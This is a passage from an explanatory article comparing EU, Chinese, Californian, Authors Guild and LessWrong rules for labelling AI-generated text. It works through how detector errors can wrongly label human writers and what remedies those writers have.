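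The code doesn't set a maximum false-positive rate. Companies must show low error rates on varied samples, including content their own system did not produce, but each may use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that watermarks are less reliable in plain text than in very long text, so companies may limit the watermark test for plain text to verified experts, including universities, the media and regulators.

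That limit prevents the public from misreading weak results, but it could leave an accused student at a disadvantage, because the university could run the test and the student could not. Anyone who runs a test can download a signed copy of the result, with a code computed from the exact text and the time of the test. This helps a little, since the student could ask for that copy and confirm that the university tested the right essay.

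Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection systems work together. For now, a checker may also have to try several companies' tools, which raises the risk of a chance match.

Detectors that look for machine style rather than a mark are optional under the code. Bontcheva and colleagues judged these detectors not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. The best products flag only about one human text in 10,000 as machine-written, but the Act also requires methods to withstand tampering and to work across companies' systems.

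According to the code, the label shows where a text came from, not whether it can be trusted. Altay and Gilardi's experiments with headlines showed that readers confuse the two, so a publisher who labels a reporter's work by mistake will probably make it less credible.

### China's "suspected" label

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, issued by the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies in March 2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must add visible notices to chatbot text and hidden labels to file metadata. Platforms then check the content users post and sort it into categories.

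| What the platform finds | What it tells readers |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | AI generated this |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI use | AI may have generated this |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | AI is suspected of having generated this |

People usually paste text into a post, which removes the metadata, so platforms often have to rely on the user's declaration or on other traces. A leftover notice from the chatbot is good evidence, but "other traces" could also include a detector's judgment of style, so text written without AI can receive the label.

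The argument for the third category is that it covers machine text whose mark someone has removed. In the example of 1,000 texts, 100 machine texts had no mark. A detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the 500 human texts would produce 95 correct "suspected" labels and 5 false ones. If it wrongly flagged 10%, as some free detectors do, 50 human texts would get the label and only about two thirds of the labels would be right. The word "suspected" admits uncertainty, but readers trust a writer less when they suspect AI, so the label can harm the writer even if readers take it literally.

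The Measures also reduce users' privacy. A user may ask an AI service for output without the visible notice, but the service must then keep records for at least six months, including who received the output. Under the EU guidelines, by contrast, providers should not process information about who created a text when marking it.

### California's act leaves out text

California's AI Transparency Act does not require anyone to mark text. Its definition of a generative AI system mentions text, but the duties to offer a detection tool and to label output apply only to images, video and audio. The act therefore can't lead to a false label on an honest writer's essay or help clear the writer of using AI. A 2025 amendment moved its start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

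### Certifying books by people

The Authors Guild, which tested five detectors on its own articles, launched a "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. An author confirms that a person wrote the book, apart from trivial amounts of AI text, and signs a licence to use the logo. Authors may use spelling and grammar tools. Readers can look up certified books in a public database. The Guild relies on the author's word, backed by a contract, and does not inspect drafts.

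That fits the Guild's view, reported by The Decoder, that no detector's result should decide a case alone. An author whose polished style resembles a chatbot's can get the mark as easily as anyone else, without handing over drafts or keystrokes. But a dishonest author can sign too. The threat of a legal claim may deter a novelist with a reputation to lose but do little to deter an anonymous seller of hundreds of titles.

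Any certificate also changes how readers see books without one. The table shows 500 human and 500 machine books under different hypothetical rates of certification.

| Scheme | Human books certified | Machine books falsely certified | Certified books that are machine-made | Uncertified books that are machine-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's word, few take part | 5% | 1% | 17% | 51% |
| Author's word, most take part | 60% | 10% | 14% | 69% |
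| Author's word, nearly all take part | 95% | 10% | 10% | 95% |
| Records of the writing required | 40% | 5% | 11% | 61% |

These rates are invented, but the difficulty is real. While few authors take part, an uncertified book is hardly more suspicious than before. Once nearly all human authors have a certificate, 95% of the books without one are machine-made. The rest are by 25 human authors who may lack a certificate only because they never heard of the scheme or objected to it on principle.

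Requiring records makes cheating harder, but in this example it keeps 300 of the 500 human authors from being certified. They might include people who write by hand, delete their drafts or don't want a company to log their typing. A publisher that accepted only certified books would reject all 300.

### LessWrong and writing as testimony

LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI, requires writers to label AI text. It doesn't issue certificates for human text, but any unlabeled text counts as a person's own words.

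The forum's 2025 policy let established users write with AI if they improved the result and vouched for it. A year earlier, the writer Gwern had proposed a similar rule that people must improve AI text before posting it, unless they present it as a sample. The 2025 policy suggested spending at least a minute on every 50 words, or 20 minutes on a 1,000-word post. It also told people not to use the typical style of an AI assistant. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the forum's 2026 announcement of new rules, this amounted in practice to a ban on AI writing. Moderators enforced it fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

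The 2026 policy starts from the idea that writing is testimony. When someone posts a claim, readers take it as evidence of what that person believes and why, and expect to be able to ask about it. If a model wrote the sentence, the author may discover when questioned that they don't believe it. This argument holds whether or not models have minds, because it requires only that someone or something else chose the words. The moderators distrust heavy AI editing for the same reason, since a model that adds a qualifier or swaps a word can change a claim without the author noticing.

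Text that a model wrote or substantially edited must now go in a block that names the model. Light editing, research help and computer code need no label. The moderators define "substantially" with the words "We'll know it when we see it."

A moderator who partly disagreed with the policy stressed a different implicit promise, that each sentence in a post deserves the reader's attention, whether or not it expresses the author's own opinion. On this view, deciding what is worth saying matters more than an honest "I". Both arguments are better reasons to care about provenance than a dislike of chatbot style, but neither is a reason to object to a person who happens to write like a chatbot.

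However, enforcement does depend on style. Software automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold for AI content. The moderators extended this from new users to established ones and said they would also lower the threshold, which can only increase the number of human posts rejected. The announcement includes neither the threshold nor an error rate, so writers can't judge their risk of rejection.

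The rule's enforcement can differ widely from its wording, as the researcher Neel Nanda found. He often dictates a rough draft, has a Gemini model turn it into prose using samples of his earlier writing, then edits the result. He thought the new wording would force him to label several of his popular posts as AI output. The moderators replied that the posts were fine, and one noted that they had all scored 0.0 on the detector. Someone who wrote every word but scored high would have their post treated as AI output, at least until a moderator stepped in.

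Nanda suggested letting authors declare that they stand by a post as much as if they had written it themselves. One moderator agreed that this was roughly the right standard but didn't trust people to apply it, since even respected users had misjudged their own AI-edited posts. He said authors could ask for an exemption before publishing. Case-by-case exemptions are sensible on a forum where moderators can talk to individual writers, but they would be hard to offer on a platform with millions of posts a day.

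### Where a wrongly labelled writer can turn

| Rule | How it could fail a human writer | What the writer can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 50 and its code | A watermark test matches by chance, or a publisher applies the wrong label | Report a wrong label to a publisher that has signed the code, or complain of a breach to a national authority |
| China's Measures | A platform detects "traces" and adds the "suspected" label | Use the platform's own complaints process, as the Measures create no appeal |
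| California's act | It offers no evidence either way about text | Nothing under the act |
| "Human Authored" | Readers suspect a book that lacks the mark | Apply for the mark |
| LessWrong's 2026 policy | Software rejects a post | Message the moderators |

The EU offers the most formal remedy. Publishers that sign the code must review well-supported reports of wrong labels and correct breaches without undue delay. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of Article 50 can also complain to the authorities, which can investigate and fine a company. But this right to complain doesn't entitle anyone to have a text declared human, and a chance match might not be a breach if the company's test met the required standard.

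LessWrong's remedy is informal but probably the quickest, because the moderators who hear the objection can publish the post the same day. Speed matters for news and argument, which lose most of their readers within days.

None of these rules stops a stranger from running a novel through a commercial detector and publishing the score, but they can help an accused writer question the result. Under the EU code, detection tools must state, where feasible, whether a result is based on metadata, a watermark or style. If it is based on a watermark, the writer can ask how many companies' tests the accuser tried and whether the text quotes a chatbot. If it is based on style, it shows only that the text resembles machine writing.
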